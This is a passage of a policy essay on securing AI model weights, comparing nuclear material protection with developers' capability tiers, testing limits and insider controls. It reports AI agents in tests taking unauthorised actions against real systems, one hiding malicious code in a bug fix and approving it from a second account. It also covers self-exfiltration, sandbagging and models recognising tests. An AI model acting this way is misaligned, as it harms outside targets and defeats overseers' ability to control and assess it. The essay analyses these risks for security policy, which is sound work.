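The approach works only if states remain much better at hacking than criminals, and AI is reducing that difference. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* goes further, reporting that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. Its cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who built tools to exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) adds that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations it describes,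 and that free software now automates each step of an attack.

Researchers demonstrated the same trend against an AI company. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI using a Claude model. Breaking into a company is easier than copying its weights, but the break-in suggests that rich governments are not the only intruders OpenAI has to guard against.

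"Removed" is probably too strong for attacks on weights. AI can supply programming skill, but a state can also place agents inside a company, influence suppliers, and bribe or threaten staff. Still, if AI let criminals defeat most SL3 defences, basic help might reduce third-party theft by only 2 percentage points. In the example, that help would avoid $1 billion of harm at a cost of $1.5 billion. Governments would need stronger defences to stop the criminals, and those defences would also stop more of their own spies.

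A government that steals a model has to protect the new copy, perhaps in a place less secure than the original data centre, and a criminal gang could then steal it. A government should subtract the harm from such a second theft, including harm to its own citizens, when it weighs the value of its spying.

### Models that copy themselves out

Rivals may also share an interest in preventing self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems without permission. Neither government would have planned the escape or could count on controlling the escaped copy. Anthropic's August report lists self-exfiltration as one of eight ways a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer would reject) could contribute to a catastrophe.

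No one has publicly reported a frontier model escaping in this way outside a test, but models have shown some of the skills involved. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. It removed their usual safeguards and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

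In the most serious case, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It hid the code in a genuine bug fix and used a second account to approve the change, although it had picked the wrong project. This is far from copying a terabyte of weights past a monitored connection, but it involves deception and work through outside systems, both of which an escaping model could use.

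Developers may not notice when a model gets online by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company misconfigured a test environment. Mowshowitz notes that models in that evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic rates the overall danger from misaligned models as low, but Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from escaping.

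Between rivals, self-exfiltration raises H without removing S. A limit on outbound data that keeps a model from getting out would also slow down a spy copying it. Governments could start instead by sharing accounts of how models tried to get out and which controls stopped them. They would have to remove details that could help an intruder, but a warning that models misuse a certain kind of test environment could still be useful to a rival without showing it how to break into the data centre.

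### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think rivals are safer if they remain somewhat vulnerable to each other. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known version of this argument in 2025. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they forecast that a great power will fear for its survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. They expect the threatened power to disrupt the rival's project by hacking its data centres or, if necessary, attacking the buildings and their power supply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

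On this view, each side holds back because it expects the other to sabotage any attempt to dominate. Perfect security would therefore be risky. If a country sealed off its data centres, its rivals could no longer see how close it was to superintelligence or quietly interrupt its work. Fear might lead them to attack earlier, and to use missiles because hacking no longer worked. A government that accepted this reasoning would not help a rival reach SL5, and might not want its own companies to reach it quickly either.

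The argument depends on the rival noticing the danger in time, deciding that an attack is worth the risk of war, and doing enough damage to stop the project, all of which are uncertain. In a newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Clark quotes a RAND strategy paper in which deterrence depends on being able to suppress a rival's AI. Where suppression is not feasible, states "can press ahead with dangerous development even when others restrain". Progress from better algorithms may be hard to see from outside, and a developer that spreads its work over many sites is harder to stop.

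Even if the argument is right, it is a poor reason to leave weights easy to steal. Theft gives another country the model and, unlike sabotage, leaves the original project running. A data centre well protected against copying would still depend on power lines and cooling systems that a rival could attack. Preventing theft conflicts with allowing sabotage mainly where isolation from outside networks would block hackers who want to disrupt a training run as well as those who want to copy weights.

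Governments could reduce that conflict by giving rivals another way to follow their progress. For example, they could disclose large training runs or keep a hotline for explaining unusual activity before the other side assumed the worst. A rival that relied less on spies for reassurance would lose less when security improved.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI risks, but their public commitments fall well short of working together to secure model weights. They held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that didn't require either country to reveal any technology.

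Contacts in 2026 covered less than a weight-security agreement would require. The July talks in Chengdu dealt with distillation and produced no concrete commitments. The unofficial experts' meeting in Beijing that month was about nuclear security.

The September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping is a more useful precedent than the nuclear one. The two leaders promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies for a while, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The agreement also did not cover espionage for national security. Each government could easily classify a rival's frontier model as a national security target, so the same wording would leave the most valuable weights unprotected.

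Verification would be harder for weights than for nuclear material, because an inventory cannot show whether weights have been copied. A government that suspected theft would have to rely on logs, intelligence or the appearance of a suspiciously similar model, and it might not want to reveal how it got that evidence.

The most promising topics for talks are therefore those that require neither side to give up spying or trust the other's hardware. The two governments could warn each other about criminal groups that target AI companies and about stolen models offered for sale. They could also agree on what counts as an emergency if a model escapes. The main nuclear security treaty covers civil material but excludes most military stocks. An AI agreement that similarly left out military models would be easier to sign, but many frontier models serve civilian and military customers from the same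 weights.

### Allies and companies in one country

The objection to helping is much weaker among allies. An American ally would also suffer if China stole an American model, so it gains from preventing state theft as well as crime. In the earlier example, the $8 billion in prevented spying was a cost to the rival. If the theft would harm the ally by the same amount, preventing it becomes an $8 billion benefit. Helping would then avoid $13 billion of expected harm and cost the ally perhaps $0.5 billion in lost spying of its own and $1 billion in revealed secrets.

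Helping an ally with security still has some drawbacks, because allies spy on each other. Kennedy ordered the first permissive action links for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, partly out of concern that an ally might seize or use one without permission. But allies can share far more than rivals can. Since 1958 the United States and Britain have exchanged information on the design of their nuclear weapons, which neither would have considered sharing with the Soviet Union.

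Companies in one country have an even stronger case for cooperating against foreign spies. An American developer would face stronger competition if a Chinese developer stole an American rival's model. Companies cannot legally steal a competitor's weights, so none can openly refuse to help on the grounds that better security would make its own spying harder. They do have commercial secrets to protect, however, and competition law may limit what they exchange.

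Some of this cooperation has begun. In August 2026 OpenAI and more than 100 other companies called for a joint defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI wants companies that run AI agents to track how people use them, test their systems for weaknesses and share useful security information with governments and other defenders. In December OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and four other companies jointly urged organisations to adopt encryption that would resist future attacks.

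The companies risk little by making these statements, because a safer internet benefits them all and none has to admit a weakness. Sharing the details of a break-in is harder, because the company that suffered it would reveal how its systems work and show its competitors how to avoid the same attack. A government can make sharing more likely by protecting companies that report incidents, or it can require them to report, as Neuberger proposes it do for security spending. The US government can do this with American developers but not with Chinese ones.

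## Grading protection by material category and by model capability

Rival governments can agree on how strictly to guard something without trusting each other's equipment. The United States, Russia and China have all joined a treaty that sorts nuclear material into three categories and sets minimum protection for each. This graded approach matches the strength of protection to the harm that theft would do. AI developers and some governments have written similar scales for models. Most use capability tiers, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards, and some use the amount of computing used in training.

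### The three nuclear categories

The categories come from an annex to the *1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. The IAEA's 2011 recommendations on physical protection, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, use essentially the same table, and national regulators copy it into their own rules. The thresholds below are for unirradiated material and appear in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix M to Part 110* and Canada's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2025).

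| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Under 2 kg but over 500 g | 500 g or less but over 15 g |
| Highly enriched uranium | 5 kg or more | Under 5 kg but over 1 kg | 1 kg or less but over 15 g |
| Uranium enriched to at least 10 but under 20 percent | Never | 10 kg or more | Under 10 kg but over 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched above natural but under 10 percent | Never | Never | 10 kg or more |

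The uranium thresholds are based only on the mass of uranium-235. The Category I thresholds are far below the IAEA's significant quantities. A thief would have to empty at least five Category II plutonium stores to collect one significant quantity, which is 8 kg.

The Convention's protection levels apply to storage and transport during international shipments. Category III material needs a storage area with controlled access. For Category II, guards or electronic devices must also watch the area constantly, and a barrier with few entrances must surround it. For Category I, only vetted people may enter, and the guards must be in close contact with a response force. Escorts must also watch a Category I shipment throughout its journey. An amendment in force since 2016 extends the treaty to material in domestic use. INFCIRC/225 gives more detailed advice on protecting this material, and recommends,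 for example, keeping Category I material in an inner area within a larger protected one. Each government assigns the categories on its territory and enforces the rules through its regulator.

Suppose one laboratory holds 10 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. That contains 9 kg of uranium-235, so it is in Category I. (The uranium that Smirnov stole from Luch contained about 1.4 kg, which puts it in Category II.) A second laboratory holds 1.8 kg of plutonium and highly enriched uranium containing 4 kg of uranium-235. Each is in Category II by itself. The Canadian regulations add up each kind of material separately, so the stock stays there. NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* counts the materials in combination, and American rules give plutonium 2.5 times the weight of uranium-235:

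4,000 g + 2.5 × 1,800 g = 8,500 g

The United States sets its Category I threshold at 5,000 g, so the same stock would need the strictest protection there. Regulators who start from the same table can therefore classify a mixed stock differently.

### Form, dilution and radiation

Thieves would prefer pure metal because it is closest to what a bomb needs. They would have to convert oxide powder into metal, and separate plutonium from the uranium in mixed fuel. The international table does not reflect most of these differences. Two kilograms of plutonium are in Category I whether they are in a single lump or spread through a large batch of fuel, although INFCIRC/225 lets a state relax protection for material that nobody could practicably recover.

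The US Department of Energy uses a finer scale for its own sites. Pure plutonium metal reaches Category I at 2 kg and high-grade oxide at 6 kg, while low-grade material normally goes no higher than Category II.

Diluting uranium does change its category. If the first laboratory mixed its 10 kg with about 39 kg of natural uranium, it would have 49 kg enriched to 19 percent. The mixture would contain about 9.3 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than before, but would be in Category III. A small change in enrichment at the 20 percent line can therefore lower the category steeply. *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, an Australian paper, notes that a device could in theory use uranium enriched to only 10 percent, but it would need a much greater mass, which is harder to steal and to build into a weapon.

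Radiation protects some material from thieves. A state may lower fuel from Category I or II by one category while the fuel's unshielded radiation exceeds 1 gray an hour at one metre. At that level, a person standing one metre away would take about four hours to absorb a dose that kills roughly half of untreated people. That would discourage most thieves, but perhaps not one who was prepared to die. Used fuel becomes less radioactive as it ages, so it can move back up a category after some decades in storage.

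### Five schemes for model weights

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework start from what a model can do. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and a withdrawn US export rule start from training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model.

| Scheme | Trigger | Required security | Who decides |
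|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons; possible sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | ASL-3 for weapons abilities; SL4 for novel weapons and automated research, but only as a recommendation to the industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | High: a list of security practices. Critical: halt development until the company has specified a stricter standard | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group; the board may reverse it |
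| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | SL2 for most; SL3 or SL4 for AI research | Google's internal safety councils |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the European Commission | Protection against outside non-state attackers, insiders and other attackers the developer expects | Developer sets its security goal; the Commission can enforce the underlying law |
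| US export rule, January 2025 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, for unpublished weights | An export licence for most destinations, with security conditions for some foreign data centres | Commerce Department |

OpenAI's security practices for models it rates High in capability include strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. Unlike Google DeepMind, OpenAI does not tie its practices to a RAND security level.

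GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that rating. OpenAI strengthened the encryption and other protection of its weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model two days later, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

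The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI held back some training runs for weeks but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It judged the new safeguards sufficient for release, but did not say in either announcement which class of thief the stronger weight protection was meant to stop. A nuclear regulator would have specified the attacker before allowing an operator to reopen a store.

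Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is harder to classify. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI is probably doubling the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, based on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, the company had judged that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

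The two statements are compatible, but they don't make clear which weights need stronger protection. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes research into defences against the best-resourced attackers and central logs of all critical development work. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 to the industry, but says it cannot commit to that level unilaterally.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any critical capability level in 2025 tests, but it reached an "alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks, a lower mark that gives Google time to prepare. If it had reached the critical level, Google's framework would have recommended SL2, which should stop a single capable professional from stealing the model. The framework also recommends SL2 for a model that could help people with few resources cause mass casualties. For a similar ability, Anthropic applies ASL-3, which covers theft by criminal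 groups and terrorists. Two companies can therefore protect models with similar abilities against quite different thieves, whereas 3 kg of plutonium is in Category I in every country that follows the treaty.

### Training compute as a substitute for mass

Training compute is the closest thing in AI to a weight on a scale. For a language model, a common estimate is:

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

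DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU threshold and about 3 percent of the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU threshold but below the American one.

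A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, so it can secure the data centre in advance. But the figure is a poor guide to danger. DeepSeek reported that V3 outscored the Llama model on most benchmarks despite using less than a tenth as much computing. Better training methods also make a fixed threshold out of date. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate cited by RAND, what took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ by December 2026. The American rule would not have covered the newer model, even though it would be just as attractive to a thief.

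The American rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one, so the exemption would widen as open-weight models improved. But the rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

The EU code similarly exempts a model from its security measures if the model is less capable than one anyone can download. For other models, developers that sign the code must take measures that include keeping a register of every place that stores the weights, encrypting the weights and commissioning independent security reviews. They must keep these measures in place until they publish the weights or securely delete them.

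A developer should compare the models on each dangerous ability separately before relying on this exemption. Kimi K3 failed at browser attacks despite its high general ability, which shows how far general ability and a specific dangerous ability can differ.

### What capability tests can miss

Laboratories measure enrichment with instruments that agree closely, and an inspector can reweigh a container if there is any doubt. A capability test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, so OpenAI treats any one round of tests as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

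A better testing method can make the same weights look much more dangerous. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best. If a model succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time, its chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5 percent

A thief trying to break into a browser can check each attempt by running it, so the higher figure is the relevant one. Giving a model new software tools can have a similar effect, even months after the developer has assigned its tier.

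Testers can also overestimate a model. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did well on that too, and used two flaws that nobody had found before.

Another problem is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Inspectors weighing plutonium do not face this problem. OpenAI's remedy for sandbagging is to find a way around it or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

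Tests used to set weight security need to cover more than tests for releasing a product, because a thief can train the model further. OpenAI's framework suggests that testers do this additional training themselves if the company plans to publish the weights. They should also do it in any test used to set weight security, because theft would give an outsider the same access.

Outside reviewers cannot always settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*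 (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other experts cannot check the conclusion as a second laboratory could check a uranium sample.

Anthropic may also recognise a change too late. *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing from Ghosts in the Machine, reports that the company admitted to investors that it had previously noticed a speed-up caused by AI only afterwards.

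### Who writes the categories

Governments negotiated the nuclear table, and no plant owner can change it. It also changes slowly. The IAEA recorded in an earlier edition of its guidance that several member states wanted the table reviewed as soon as possible, but the main thresholds are still those of 1979.

AI companies can change their tiers whenever they like. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced that promise with plans the company expects to carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the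 pace.

That argument works for weight theft only if the thief could steal an equally dangerous model from someone else. Anthropic partly allows for this by promising that, if it had a clear lead with a model that met the automated-research threshold, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained.

An earlier change directly affected protection against theft. On 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing that ASL-3 was in force, Anthropic widened the group of insiders whom the standard does not require it to protect against. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at that level came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's refusals than from theft. A graded approach can justify weaker protection against theft if theft would add little harm. But outsiders had no independent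 regulator to tell them whether Anthropic had corrected the standard or made it easier to meet.

OpenAI also began rewriting its rules as a model approached their highest level, Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the rewrite on 18 August, after agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI was therefore revising the rules while deciding how they applied to its own product. The timing is not evidence of bad faith, because OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

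The existing framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Governments with nuclear material respond to a badly guarded store elsewhere by trying to improve its security rather than relaxing their own.

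Some revision is unavoidable, because nobody knew in 2023 how to measure automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic changed that threshold again so that steady overall progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI, and admitted that the threshold had proved difficult to define. A government regulator would face the same difficulty, but it would not be setting limits on its own products. The EU comes closest to having such a regulator. The Commission can fine developers under the AI Act, but those that sign the code still define their own security goals.

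### Why rough grading can beat uniform protection

Uniform protection would avoid some of these problems, but it would have to be affordable for every model and strong enough for the most dangerous one. Strict controls are expensive. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent, not counting any delay to researchers.

Suppose a developer has ten models, one of them dangerous. Theft of the dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm, and theft of any other would cause 1. Each unprotected model has a 20 percent chance of being stolen. The developer can provide either moderate protection for all ten, which cuts each model's chance to 12 percent, or strict protection for two, which cuts their chance to 2 percent each.

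| How the developer spends its budget | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Moderate protection for all ten | 13.1 |
| Strict protection for two, when tests always find the dangerous model | 3.6 |
| Strict protection for two, when tests miss it 30 percent of the time | 9.0 |
| Strict protection for two chosen at random | 17.9 |

With these invented figures, grading is better unless the tests miss the dangerous model more than about 53 percent of the time. Tests can therefore be much less accurate than a uranium assay and still be useful. But they do harm if a developer trusts a wrong result and leaves its most dangerous model unguarded. Giving every model a basic level of protection reduces that danger.

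Developers can also move a model up a tier when their tests are too poor to rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did it with Astra in August. Some harmless models will get expensive protection as a result, but that is usually a smaller mistake than leaving a dangerous one exposed.

A developer could use training compute as a first filter, placing every run above a certain size under strict protection from the start and relaxing the controls only after thorough tests. It could lower the threshold as training methods improve. Astra's weights would then have had the stronger protection throughout training, rather than only after the test results in August.

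## Insider controls and security testing

Even the strictest tier of protection has to let some people in. Nuclear operators limit what those people can do and test their defences with mock attacks. An AI developer can copy much of this, because these measures depend more on people than on the properties of plutonium. The main complication is that programs and AI agents, as well as staff, use model weights.

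### Insiders in the record of nuclear thefts

Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, bulk material disappeared unnoticed, and they think insiders took that too. Hobbs and Moran (2015) also write in *Insider Threats* that insiders committed or assisted all openly reported thefts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

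Few reported incidents involve fissile material. States had reported 290 incidents connected with trafficking or malicious intent to the IAEA by 2019, of which 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. Hobbs and Moran took half of their ten case studies from outside the nuclear industry, including a diamond mine and a casino.

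Insiders were involved in all ten cases, but ten cases are too few to show that insiders are involved in nearly every theft. If the true rate were only 74 percent, ten independent cases would still all involve insiders about 5 percent of the time. Insiders may also dominate the record partly because fences and guards already stop most outsiders. Those barriers don't stop remote hackers, so insiders will probably account for a smaller share of attempts to steal weights.

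Guards can also steal the material they protect. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. About 10 percent of the crimes in one database involved several insiders working together, and in 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium.

### The two-person rule

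Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with the material. Two authorised people must enter together and stay in sight of each other, and each must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Hobbs and Moran found no sign of this rule at Luch, where Smirnov worked. A related practice, separation of duties, means that nobody who could take material could also hide the loss. Smirnov, however, both handled the uranium and kept its records.

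The two-person rule works best when staff cannot choose their partners. Suppose two of a site's 200 authorised staff are thieves working together. They can pair up if staff choose their own partners, but if a supervisor pairs people at random, the chance that a given pair consists of the two thieves is 1 in 19,900.

Coercion can defeat the two-person rule even when both people are honest. Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault together. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the managers to help and took £26 million.

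In 2025, Anthropic listed two-person approval for access to weights among its ASL-3 controls. RAND's 2024 report recommends reducing the number of people who can access the weights. For training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels that match SL1 to SL5. From the third level up, they recommend using cryptography to split control of a key among several people, so that using it requires, for example, any three of five. From the fourth, they also require two people or a team for access to the most sensitive methods.

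The two-person rule works differently for computer access than in a plutonium store, where the second person can see what the first is doing. An engineer who approves a colleague's request for access usually sees only a description of the task, and the colleague may then run any command the access allows. It is safer to have two people approve a particular program and have the system block anything else.

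People cannot approve every use of a model's weights. If a developer has a thousand sets of serving chips that each restart and reload the weights once a day, and each approval takes a minute, every approver would need nearly 17 hours a day. Anyone facing that many identical requests would soon stop reading them. A developer can instead automate routine loading and require two people to approve rarer events, such as changing the loading program or giving someone new access.

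AI agents can defeat the rule without a human accomplice. One agent in the British test of July 2026 approved its own malicious change through a second account. Two agents running the same model are also poor checks on each other, because an instruction that misleads one will probably mislead both. At least one approver should therefore be a person, using a login that no agent can access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an internal coding assistant with broad access may show staff information they have no permission to see.

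Software also has advantages over a guard because it can pick the approver at random, record every command and end access after an hour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend granting powerful access only when someone needs it, and at the fourth level they add compulsory holidays and job rotation. A theft that needs regular attention is more likely to be discovered when someone else does the thief's job for two weeks.

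### Background and reliability checks

The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program continues to check staff after they are hired if they have access to certain nuclear materials, explosive devices or facilities. Department rules require a high-level security clearance, a yearly review by a supervisor, a medical assessment, and random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. The department's *What Is the HRP?* also lists a psychological test every third year. For civil plants, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes less frequent random drug testing for most employees.

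Bunn and Sagan warn against relying on such checks. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Sharif Mobley had worked at five American nuclear plants before Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He had talked to fellow union members about a coming holy war, but apparently none of them reported it. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 percent had already caused concern among supervisors or colleagues, and their organisations had ignored the signs.

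Checks can also flag far more innocent people than thieves, because thieves are rare. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal, and a check flags 80 percent of would-be thieves and 5 percent of everyone else. More than 98 percent of the people it flags would be innocent, and it would still miss one would-be thief in five. A flag therefore justifies a closer look, but is a poor reason to dismiss someone.

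Some AI rules now include vetting. The EU's Code of Practice calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could read a model's unreleased weights. From the third level up, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend screening new staff and monitoring accounts for unusual behaviour.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented insider theft from an AI developer involved no model weights. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026). In those months he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He downloaded the material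 to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work while he was in China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. The sentence was one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. The State Department has sanctioned his business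 network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That is not reassuring, because Ding was still able to continue for about a year. A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since the thefts began three years later, around the time the first Chinese company was trying to recruit him. Continued monitoring could have found the uploads, the outside job and, if prosecutors are right, the badge.

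The Ding case is better evidence about training methods and chip designs than about weights. Even at a megabyte per page, his 2,000 pages would total 2 gigabytes, or 0.2% of a 1-terabyte weight file. A limit on outbound data would hardly have slowed him, and a two-person rule for weights would not have covered his documents.

Developers also cannot rely on punishment to deter thieves. Smirnov received three years' probation for stealing weapons-grade uranium, and Ding's sentence was short compared with the years of work that went into the designs he stole from Google.

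### Vetting an international workforce

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) compares leading AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities. For the riskiest models, it recommends federal vetting, security clearances and continuous security training for staff.

American clearances are normally open only to citizens, while AI companies recruit worldwide. A clearance requirement could exclude many of the people who build the models, and some would join competitors. The United States made a similar mistake in 1950, when it withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist suspected of communist sympathies. In 1955 it sent him to China, where he led the missile programme. Vetting can also miss spies, as when British security officers cleared Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

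A vetting scheme could create the resentment it was meant to detect if employees believed it targeted their nationality. Baweja, Dunning and Rogers (2025) list abusive leadership and unfair treatment among the conditions that raise the risk of attacks by radicalised insiders at sites with nuclear or radioactive material. Employees who felt targeted would also have less reason to report problems to the people running the scheme.

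Defenders of vetting can reply that it should depend on access rather than nationality. If only 30 of a company's 3,000 employees can read the weights, the company needs to vet only those 30 strictly, or 1 percent of its staff. Everyone else can use the model through software that doesn't expose the weights. The checks can cover debts, outside jobs and approaches from intelligence services without excluding any nationality.

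This reply is convincing for weights but much less so for training methods, which researchers have to discuss to improve them. Besides limiting travel, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require staff to report certain relationships and would review staff publications, starting at their fourth level. A developer could reasonably impose such rules on a few projects, but applying them to every researcher might slow its progress more than theft would.

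Vetting does little against threats to an employee's family, a particular danger for staff with relatives in an authoritarian country. Excluding all such staff would punish them for being vulnerable. A developer can instead make it easy to report threats without penalty and ensure that no employee can copy the weights alone.

### The international commitment on insiders

In the IAEA's *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats* (INFCIRC/908, 2024), 35 states and INTERPOL say they intend to adopt national measures against insider threats. These include two-person rules, vetting, drug and alcohol testing, better accounting for nuclear material, tests of the controls, and ways for staff to report their own problems without blame.

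The commitment is loose because states promise actions that "may include one or more" of those on the list. A government could therefore comply by running a training programme without changing its vaults. Fifteen of the states endorsed further commitments added in 2024, which include attending a regional meeting or using the group's training materials.

The group is nonetheless active. It began with 27 states in 2016, and NNSA reports that more than 200 people from 65 countries attended its 2024 symposium. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) names it as one of three such initiatives that still produce results, while most others have stagnated. But Russia, China, India and Pakistan have not joined, so the statement is better evidence of cooperation among friendly states than among nuclear rivals.

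Governments could write a similar statement for AI developers without revealing how any company protects its weights. Most of the list would need little change, but drug tests have no equivalent for AI agents, so governments would have to add rules on what agents may access and who is responsible for them.

### Mock attacks on nuclear sites

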